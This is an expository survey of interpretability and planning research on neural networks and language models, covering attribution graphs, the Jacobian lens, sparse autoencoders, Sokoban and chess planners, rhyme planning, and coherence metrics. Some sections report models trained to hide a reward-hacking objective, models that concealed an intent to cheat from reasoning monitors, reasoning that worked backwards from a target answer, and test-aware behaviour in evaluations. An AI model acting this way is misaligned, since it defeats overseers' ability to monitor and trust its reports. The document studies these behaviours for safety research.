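Attribution graphs combine these ideas to trace a chain of steps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used them on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and it answered "Austin". It could have memorised a link between the two cities, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled its capital.

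To find out, they first built a replacement model, using a method described in their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the original model's MLP layers using 30 million features that people can often interpret. For the prompt they were studying, they then added error terms to correct the transcoder's errors and copied the attention patterns from the original model. With those patterns fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them, so a feature with a strength of 4 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 2. The attribution graph shows the features as points and these contributions as arrows. The researchers removed the points and arrows that hardly affected the answer and grouped similar features by hand.

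In the graph for this prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that push the model to name a capital. Together these favour "Austin". An arrow also runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses both the two-step route and a memorised shortcut at once.

All of this describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested whether it also holds in the original. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

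The last result is the most convincing because few changes to a network would produce the particular wrong answer that the explanation predicts, whereas damage to almost any important part can spoil an answer. Lindsey and colleagues also give the most weight to the model's final answers. Their intervention method guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the effects on features in earlier layers, which makes that agreement weaker evidence.

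### What the graphs leave out

The researchers estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they write, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose their examples because the method worked on them, so the Dallas example shows that two-step reasoning can happen inside the model but not how often it does.

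Some of the gaps come from the graph's design. It takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model moved information from one word to another, and nobody can interpret the error terms. The labels also leave out detail. One "Texas" feature responds to text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with Dallas but could matter a great deal in another prompt. A trained researcher can usually get the overall picture from a graph in an hour or two but needs more time to confirm it, and each graph explains only one response to one prompt.

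Lindsey et al. also examined a model that colleagues had trained to have the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, which automatically score answers during reinforcement learning. These reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate and to poems followed by a rhyme about the task. One feature represented these flaws. It was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. Suppressing a group of such features cut the probability of an unrequested rhyme from about 48% to about 12%.

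This is close to what an alignment auditor would want, but the features for the hidden objective explained only part of the chocolate example. Suppressing them changed the model's suggested soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables, yet most of the push towards chocolate came from ordinary cooking features, through connections that training had apparently built in separately. Someone who watched only the hidden-objective features would have missed most of the cause. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their tools found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only slight evidence in a safety case, because the tools could easily have missed a problem.

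### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied a cheaper method to much newer Anthropic models. Their Jacobian lens lists the words that an internal state makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ they compute a matrix

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

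where h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The matrix records how a slight change at layer ℓ typically shifts the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts. To examine a new activation, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's own last step, which turns the result into a ranked list of words. Because of the averaging, a word can rank high even if the model is not about to say it.

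Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers "spider" ranked high, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and swapped them, leaving everything else unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. In a separate arithmetic example, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the ranking in that order in successive layers.

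Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model used "spider" as an intermediate step before it had worked out the number, and that the swap didn't work merely because the "spider" direction contains some of the direction for 8.

Anthropic invited Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues to assess the work, which they did in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One contributor, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. But on some of his prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate, so the argument from timing is weaker on those prompts.

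Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activity that a few of these word directions can account for. It never made up more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. To test its effect on answers, the researchers took probes for the unspoken steps in 90 questions and split each probe into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, although that part held only 10–15% of the probe's variance. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped it from affecting the J-space. The share of activity that a method captures is therefore a poor measure of how much behaviour it explains.

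Much of what the model does bypasses the J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. Asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Suppressing the J-space more broadly reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but barely affected sentiment classification. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the model also mostly retained fluent speech, correct grammar and recall of simple facts.

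Gurnee and colleagues also developed a training method from this work. They reasoned that if a model reasons with words it is ready to say, teaching it what to say when interrupted should also affect how it behaves when it isn't interrupted. They trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its ethical principles whenever someone stopped it mid-task and asked it to reflect. On a test of whether it would admit to inventing a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked it to reflect during the test. Suppressing 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection brought the score back to 0.22. On a second test of deception, the same procedure reversed only part of the improvement, so some of that change must have happened elsewhere in the network or in words not on their list.

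The lens covers only concepts that a single token can name, and it lists words without showing how they relate. The lists make no sense in roughly the first third of the network, and sometimes in later layers. When the researchers swapped concepts such as countries, months and number words in 16 kinds of question, the answer they predicted ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. Nanda points out that the method finds the variables in a computation but reveals little about how the model calculates them. He expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms.

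The paper's title refers to a theory of human consciousness in which information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop that theory, see close parallels but also large differences, such as the brain's self-sustaining activity. The swap results do not depend on this comparison.

The Spanish example is worrying for alignment because a bad habit that training has made automatic might bypass the J-space, as fluent Spanish does. Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that monitoring the J-space would be sufficient, or that every sophisticated plan must appear there.

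### Testing the tools

In 2025, Smith and colleagues examined whether sparse autoencoders were worth the effort that they and others had put into them. If the features that autoencoders find match concepts the model uses, a detector built from a few of those features should rely less on coincidental patterns in the training data and work better on unfamiliar inputs. They trained detectors of harmful intent for Google's Gemma 2 9B on 4,046 prompts, then tested the detectors on prompts from other sources that used new tricks to get past safeguards.

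Ordinary probes were almost perfect, even on the new prompts. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. One with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the new prompts, and training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse when trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

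The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool, since they had revealed the bracket problem. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods were about as good at spotting such accidental patterns. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real models may differ from this artificial setting, but nobody can run the same check on them because their true features are unknown.

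Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used a similar strategy on neuroscience in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, while it ran Donkey Kong and two other games, and studied it with methods that neuroscientists use on brains. When they disabled one transistor at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only one game from working. These transistors perform tiny generic operations that one game happened to depend on, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor," as a neuroscientist might. Jonas and Kording found real patterns in the data, but the methods did not show how the chip processes information.

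A feature with a tidy label could mislead researchers in the same way. The best reply is that experiments on language models involve a stricter test than removing a part and seeing what breaks. Researchers used their explanation of the Dallas prompt to predict "Sacramento" before they intervened, and they had labelled the features before they measured the effects. They can also repeat a run exactly and change one direction at a time, which nobody can do in a brain. This answers the objection for the computations they tested, but it doesn't justify trusting a label in prompts where nobody has tried a similar intervention.

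### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

The ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer a network so that people could work out what it will do by reading it, much as they can with a program. Lee Sharkey and colleagues survey the obstacles in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Researchers would have to divide the network into parts, describe what each part does and check the descriptions, and none of these steps has a settled method. In a sparse autoencoder, for instance, a feature for a general concept can stay inactive in cases that a more specific feature covers, so a feature labelled "lying" might not respond to one particular kind of lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that all the flaws in sparse autoencoders can be fixed, and are not sure that a model contains one true set of concepts to find.

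They favour the pragmatic aim of building tools that help with a practical task and comparing them with the simplest alternative. By this standard, an approximate explanation is good enough if it helps someone find out why a model misbehaved. Lindsey and colleagues reply that such comparisons can undervalue exploration. A probe can easily test an idea once someone has it, but finding the right idea may be harder, and it should get harder still as models become more complex. The toxic persona is evidence for their view, since Wang and colleagues found it by searching through features rather than guessing it in advance.

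Developers have used interpretability in system cards, the reports they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. For its 2025 card on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic looked for features that represent the idea that a situation is fake or a test. Suppressing some of them made the model misbehave more often in certain tests. Gurnee and colleagues report a similar effect from suppressing words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the J-space. These experiments are direct evidence that good test results can depend partly on a model recognising the test, which behaviour alone could not establish. They don't show how often the model would misbehave in real use, because suppressing a feature may put the network in a state it would never reach by itself.

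### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is far easier than interpreting activations. But a model generates this text the same way it generates any other, so the text explains the answer only if the answer depends on it. Researchers can test this by changing the prompt, such as by adding a hint, and checking whether the answer changes while the reasoning never mentions the hint. They can also edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes to match.

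Lindsey and colleagues examined the activations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, the model was given a calculation that was too hard for it, along with a target answer. Its written steps looked like a calculation, but inside the network it worked backwards from the target to pick an intermediate value that would lead there. Its account of simpler sums is also unreliable. The network adds two numbers using separate pathways for the last digit and the rough size of the result, but, as Dehaene and colleagues note, a model's description of its method has little to do with how it got the answer.

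Writing out reasoning can also help a model reach the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 kept much more of its ability to solve school mathematics problems if it could write out its reasoning than if it had to answer at once. They interpret this to mean that the model used the text to store intermediate results it would otherwise have had to hold internally. Reading a model's reasoning should therefore be most informative on tasks the model can't do without writing it out.

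Training can make a model's text less informative. Developers had penalised the model with the hidden objective for mentioning the flaws it was exploiting, and it learned not to disclose them when asked, while the related features stayed active in every conversation. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI also found that a model penalised for writing down its intention to cheat could learn to leave the intention out and go on cheating. Developers who rely on monitoring this text therefore need to test the monitoring again on each new model.

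## Do trained networks plan, and how?

Deep Blue looked ahead because its programmers wrote a procedure for looking ahead. Nobody writes one into a language model, but training could produce one if looking ahead reduced the model's error or earned it more reward. Researchers have good evidence that some networks learn to plan, meaning that they form and use representations of future steps without being programmed to. The clearest examples are small networks that play games, while the evidence from language models is patchier.

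### The hypothesis of learned optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A training program is an optimiser, because it searches through settings of the weights for ones with a low error. The network it produces might also be an optimiser, in which case the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser and its objective a mesa-objective.

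*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimiser by whether it searches internally, not by what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. Similarly, training optimises a network to recognise images well, but the network itself usually does no optimising.

Hubinger and colleagues warn that the objective a network learns to pursue, which they call the mesa-objective, may differ from the training objective. This is one possible cause of goal misgeneralisation. An agent rewarded for reaching doors that all happen to be red might learn to search for red things, then plan good routes to red furniture in a maze whose doors are blue. In their terms, inner alignment is the task of matching the mesa-objective to the training objective, and outer alignment is the task of matching the training objective to what the programmers want. They also worry that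 a search procedure could find extreme actions that nobody intended.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) raised the possibility that training produces mesa-optimisers, networks that themselves carry out a search, and said that the conditions under which this happens were very poorly understood. It also assumed that a network that searches will have a coherent objective, but conceded in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

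The word "planning" covers several abilities that experiments need to separate. A network can store information about a future step and never use it. It can use a stored step to decide what to do now without having considered alternatives. Or it can compare several courses of action and choose one, which Hubinger and colleagues call search. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, show why being able to read a future step from a network's activity is weak evidence that it plans. If a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict many of its later outputs, although counting in twos requires no planning.

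### A network that plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull the boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how one network solves it. The network learned by reinforcement learning alone, without a simulator for trying out moves. It has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Each layer's memory contains 32 grids called channels, and each channel holds one number for each square of the board.

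The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 of them store paths. For example, a high number at some square in a "right" channel for boxes means that a box on that square will later go right. Following the numbers from square to square gives the whole plan, such as two pushes down and then two to the right. The network builds these paths as follows:

1. It places positive numbers next to boxes and targets. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
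2. Learned weights extend each path to the next square in the same direction. Weaker weights extend it round a corner, so paths turn mainly when they can't continue straight on.
3. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative numbers, which stop the extension. Targets stop it in the same way.
4. If a path runs into an obstacle, the same weights that extend paths carry the negative number back along it. This erases the last few steps and lets another path take over.
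5. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon suppressed the other, but when the researchers removed the weights through which "down" and "right" compete, both stayed active.

To test how much the network relies on stored paths, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had kept from the previous step, so that the network had to recompute the paths from the current picture. This cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels than other channels, they also erased just 37 path channels chosen at random, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%. They also edited the box channels to change the agent's next action, and succeeded 86.3% of the time.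 The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but after they strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40 by 40 level.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser. The numbers in its path channels work rather like estimates of how good each move is, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the network chooses the move with the highest number. These estimates differ from the training reward, which deducted 0.1 for every step, because the path channels don't record how long a path is. The network still tends to take short routes because it builds each route from both ends, and the ends of a short route meet sooner. If each end grows by one square at a time, a route of six squares is complete after three rounds and a route of ten after five, by which time the network may already have settled on the shorter one. The researchers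 used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

Training with reward alone produced a network that stores future steps, uses them and chooses between alternatives. One could object that it never scores a complete plan against an objective. It chooses locally between competing path segments, and some of its weights favour one direction over another for no good reason. Whether the network has an "explicitly represented" objective depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

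It is harder to say how far the result extends. The researchers also found the main mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately, but all had the same design, with a memory laid out like the board and a loop that gives paths time to grow. A language model has no memory laid out like the situations it deals with. The Sokoban network's objective is also limited to the game, so the result doesn't show that training would give a more general system aims beyond its tasks.

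### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that combines a neural network with a hand-written search procedure. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. Without the search procedure, the network picks a move in a single pass through 15 layers and still plays at a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess. It could do this by looking ahead or by recognising patterns that usually call for a certain move.

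The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one of these, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook then delivers checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should need information about h4 to choose the knight move, although no piece moves there until two turns later.

Leela's network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could test this by activation patching, replacing one square's activity at a time with that from a slightly altered position. In the tenth layer, patching the destination of the third move lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average, by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the square that differed between the two positions and the destination of the first move, the most sensitive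 other square had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

They also found an attention head that often carries information from the destination of the third move back to the destination of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this head to zero cut the probability of the correct move by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had much less effect. A probe could read the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

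The network therefore stores future moves and uses them, at least in these puzzles. But the researchers chose puzzles where look-ahead seemed likely, and did not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Their selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. The results were weaker in the other 17% of the selected puzzles.

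The experiments on the best line of play don't show whether the network considers other lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that it does, and that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead. The paper also finds that look-ahead varies greatly from one position to another.

Even when a network looks ahead, it may not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' analyses on "forgotten" puzzles to test whether look-ahead had failed or had worked normally but been overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. If so, someone who found the plan inside the network could still predict the wrong move.

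### Planning a rhyme

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could choose a rhyme when it reaches the end of the line or plan it earlier. The best-known evidence of planning comes from Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote, "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added "green" instead, it ended the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. The strongest evidence is that these interventions also changed the middle of the line, which means the planned word had shaped the words leading up to it.

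*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a model that outsiders cannot examine. Several groups have since looked for the same behaviour in models with public weights, and their results differ.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on the carrot line. The model continued, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, so Gemma had improvised the rhyme. Haiku would have planned it, but the poems alone don't show this difference.

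The same small model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. One task was to sort pairs of values by the second value in each pair. In Python, the instruction for this ends in "x[1]". A feature that promotes "1" was already active when the model was predicting the comma before this instruction. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. On similar tasks, and even from one token to the next, the model switched between planning and improvising.

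In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where information about a coming rhyme is located in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the rhyme from the activity at the line break. They then replaced this activity with activity from a line that ended differently, for example with "fear" instead of "fright". Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 63% of runs at the most effective layer. The replacement had little or no effect in the other 13 models, so they hardly used the rhyme information at the line break, even where a probe could read it.

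The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%. The contrast between models is better supported, because a second method with far more prompts gave the same result for the three largest models. Size alone does not explain the contrast, since Llama-3.1-70B is much bigger than Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma to five attention heads that copy the rhyme from the end of the first line to the line break.

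This doesn't prove that the other models fail to plan, because they could keep the plan somewhere else. Replacing the activity at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in most of them. But replacing it in the early layers is much like editing the word in the prompt, so a model that improvised would also rhyme with the new word.

Maar and colleagues used a test that gets round this problem by looking at the words in between. They calculated a steering vector, a change to a model's activity that should favour one rhyme over another:

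v = 1.5 × (average activity for lines ending in "-ight" − average activity for lines ending in "-ing")

Maar and colleagues added such vectors at a single point near the end of the first line, in 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. In one example, the steered model replaced "Soaring above where true joy will sing" with "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check whether the new wording led up to the new rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. With no rhyme to copy, the model still chose a word with the planned rhyme more often than chance. Without steering, all the models did this to some degree. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal, and present even in models with a billion weights, though weaker there.

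Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion from studying Qwen3 models. They count something as planning only if a representation of a later word causes the model both to write that word and to prepare for it. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". The model with 14 billion weights chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and suppressing its features for words like "accountant" made the correct article less likely. Models with 4 and 8 billion weights often failed but did much better when the researchers made these features five times as strong, so they apparently had a weak form of the mechanism.

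In couplets, steering changed the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger Qwen3 models, but the new wording didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the old wording. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by removing the last word from both the line written under steering and the original line. The steered model was equally likely to finish either line with the new rhyme. They saw preparation mostly for short phrases, such as "in the night".

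The two groups asked slightly different questions. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line and the steering still indicated which rhyme to use, so the model could finish almost any line correctly. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes small effects of the wording easier to detect. The results are compatible if these models slightly favour a rhyme as they write but rarely build a whole line around it.

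None of these experiments demonstrates search. A model can store one rhyme and write towards it without comparing it with others. The Haiku experiment comes closest, since two candidate words were active at once, but the researchers did not show the model trying out whole lines and picking the best. Hanna and Ameisen found that different tasks use different circuits, as did Maar and colleagues. Hanna and Ameisen think that language models learn to plan one common task at a time. If so, finding that a model plans its rhymes is only weak evidence that it plans anything else.

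### Tic-tac-toe and reinforcement learning

Pretraining may give a model little reason to plan. Hanna and Ameisen explain that if a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" during pretraining, it still continues from the correct "an" in the training text. In reinforcement learning, a model usually has to continue from its own mistakes, which may give it more reason to plan.

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) looked for such an effect in tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to solve completely. They trained three language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, to write some reasoning and then give the best move. Before this training, the models found the best move in at most 8% of positions, even when software forced them to use the required format. Afterward, they found it in 27% to 76%, depending on the model and set-up.

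Nagar and Tan then trained probes to read several properties of a position from the best model's activity. The probes could perfectly read whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, both before and after reinforcement learning. They could only partly read strategic properties, such as whether the player must block, and reinforcement learning did not improve this. It did make the game's progress much more prominent in the model's activity. Nagar and Tan conclude that reinforcement learning taught the models to make better use of information that was already explicit in the prompt.

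Its behaviour fits this interpretation. Rotating or reflecting a board doesn't change the strategy, but the model chose matching moves only about 57% of the time. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the researchers drew the board with text characters instead of describing it in sentences.

The study is good evidence that a model's score can rise a lot without a matching improvement in its internal representation of strategy. It doesn't settle what happens in the most capable models, which are far larger than the models tested and are trained on long and varied tasks. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 legal positions, so a model can play it well by learning which features of a board go with which moves. Sokoban has far too many positions for that, which may be one reason reinforcement learning produced a planner there. Nagar and Tan also measured the model at the end of the prompt, before it had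 written any reasoning, and they acknowledge that they would have missed any strategy it worked out as it wrote. They do not claim that their results describe the most capable models.

### Textbook search and written reasoning

A textbook search program has a rule for what each action leads to, a test for whether it has reached the goal, and a list of the positions it still has to explore. The A* algorithm, for instance, always continues from the position with the lowest value of

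f = g + h

where g is the cost of getting there and h is an estimate of the remaining cost. If h is never too high, the route A* settles on is the cheapest one possible.

The Sokoban network has a rough counterpart to most of this. Its path-extending weights encode what each push does, it grows paths from both ends as in bidirectional search, a textbook method, and it backtracks by erasing paths. But it works on the whole board at once, keeps no running total of costs, and isn't guaranteed to find the best route, or any route. Its goal is also built into the weights that respond to targets, whereas changing one test gives a textbook program a new goal. Researchers understand the chess network's look-ahead less well, and what they have found in language models mostly resembles remembering a destination rather than exploring routes to it.

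These networks also do little computation before each move. The chess network has 15 layers in which to choose a move, and the Sokoban network has nine steps of computation. Showing the Sokoban network the first picture ten times before it could move gave it more computation and raised its solve rate by 4.7%. A language model likewise does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Maar and colleagues cite an argument from other researchers that such a system cannot do principled reasoning on its own.

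Written reasoning largely removes this limit. A model can write down a plan, check it, reject it and write another, using the text as its memory, so the number of steps depends on how much it writes. Each token may need only a modest computation, but the model and its text together can carry out a process much closer to textbook search than anything the networks described above do internally. A model that barely plans within a single pass may therefore still be able to plan extensively when it reasons in writing.

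Written search is also easier to inspect, because the text may show the alternatives and the reasons for choosing between them. But hidden planning can steer what gets written, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a target answer. Maar and colleagues point to similar results with other models that researchers had nudged towards wrong answers.

### Which alignment arguments need internal search

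Some arguments about alignment are much weaker if a model does not search. Hubinger and colleagues' worry about extreme actions is strongest for a system that can evaluate actions it has never tried. A model that relies on a collection of learned habits can also go wrong in a new situation, but there is less reason to expect its errors to combine to produce one outcome. For these arguments, whether the model searches matters more than whether it does so in hidden activity or in text.

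The narrower claim that a model could scheme without leaving any trace in its written reasoning depends on hidden planning. Hanna and Ameisen found little complex hidden planning in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights, which is mildly reassuring about models of that size. But they also found that the ability grows with scale, and nobody has run comparable tests on the largest commercial models. Preparing the word "an" is also much simpler than concealing a plan over weeks of work.

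An optimistic proposal also depends on internal search. If a model's objective is stored in one identifiable place, developers might read it and perhaps correct it. Taufeeque and colleagues did something like this in Sokoban, where they knew what a plan had to look like. If a language model has no single objective, or has a different planning circuit for each task, developers may find no such objective to read.

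Many other arguments require only competent long-term behaviour. The CoinRun experiment demonstrated goal misgeneralisation without establishing that the agents used search. Arguments about power-seeking concern which options an agent takes, so they apply equally to an agent that calculates the value of resources and to one that has learned to acquire them whenever it can. The mechanism does affect how far the behaviour is likely to extend. A system that plans can find a way round an obstacle it has never met, while one that relies on habits may fail. Tests with unfamiliar obstacles can measure this difference without examining the network's internals.

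The Sokoban network plans, which disproves the claim that neural networks are only bundles of heuristics and therefore cannot plan. However, a good result does not by itself show that a network planned, because Gemma-2-2B produced its rhyme without planning.

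## Do more capable models pursue goals more consistently?

A system that can plan may still change its goals from day to day, but the classic argument for catastrophe requires it to pursue the same wrong goal for a long time. People who accept this argument often expect more capable systems to be more consistent, since an agent that keeps undoing its own work achieves little. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher now at Anthropic, predicted the opposite in 2023. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) summarises his "hot mess theory of intelligence" as the view that more intelligent systems tend to behave less coherently, so that a single goal describes them less well. If he is right, the failures of advanced AI will resemble industrial accidents more than a takeover.

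His evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and the last six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed set of goals explains what each one does. In every category, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But defining coherence this way favours simple things. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that it makes a thermostat more coherent than Google. A thermostat has only one thing to do, whereas a more intelligent system can pursue many goals competently.

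### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, wanted a measurement instead of opinions. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its answers vary but average out to the right one.

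In the simple case of a question whose right answer is yes, error-incoherence equals accuracy. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, a model that answers correctly on 90% of runs has an average answer of 0.9. Its squared bias is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Its error-incoherence is the variance divided by the sum of the two, or 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9. For a model that is right on a share p of runs, the same calculation gives p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p. A model that improves from 60% to 90% accuracy therefore automatically becomes more "incoherent" by this measure.

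The two can differ over a set of questions because Hägele and colleagues add up the variance and the error across all the questions before dividing. Suppose a model scores 50% on a set of yes/no questions. Its error-incoherence is 0 if it always gets the same half right, and 0.5 if it gets every question right on half of the runs. With more than two options, error-incoherence also depends on which wrong answers the model gives. Under squared error, a model that picks the right one of four answers on 10% of runs has an error-incoherence of 0.1 if it always makes the same mistake, and 0.4 if it spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three answers.

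The main results for multiple-choice tests use a different decomposition, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The researchers asked the commercial models for a probability for each option, and the error on a run is −ln f, where f is the probability the model gave to the right answer. Suppose a question has two options. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 on every run, its error-incoherence is 0. If it alternates between 0.9 and 0.5, the average is still 0.7, but its error-incoherence is about 0.28, so here the measure does detect inconsistency that accuracy would miss.

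The link with accuracy returns when a model answers with a single letter. The KL formula can't handle a probability of zero, so the researchers replace zeros with about 10^−12. Their formula then gives an error-incoherence close to 1 on any question where the model's most frequent answer is correct. They report similar patterns for all their versions of the measure, but we still have to check whether changes in accuracy could have produced each result.

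### Longer reasoning

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, all from 2025 or earlier. The models answered general-knowledge questions, graduate-level science questions, and safety questions, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. They also tried to fix bugs in real software. The researchers collected at least 30 runs per question. For the software tasks, they recorded which of the project's automatic tests each attempt passed and used squared error. The error-incoherence for any single test therefore equals its pass rate.

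They then sorted the questions by how long the models had reasoned or how many actions the models had taken. Error-incoherence rose with length on all of these tasks. Accuracy was lower on the questions that took more reasoning, so if error-incoherence had merely followed accuracy, it would have fallen too.

Models also reason longer about harder questions, where we would expect them to guess more. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but the longer runs were substantially more inconsistent.

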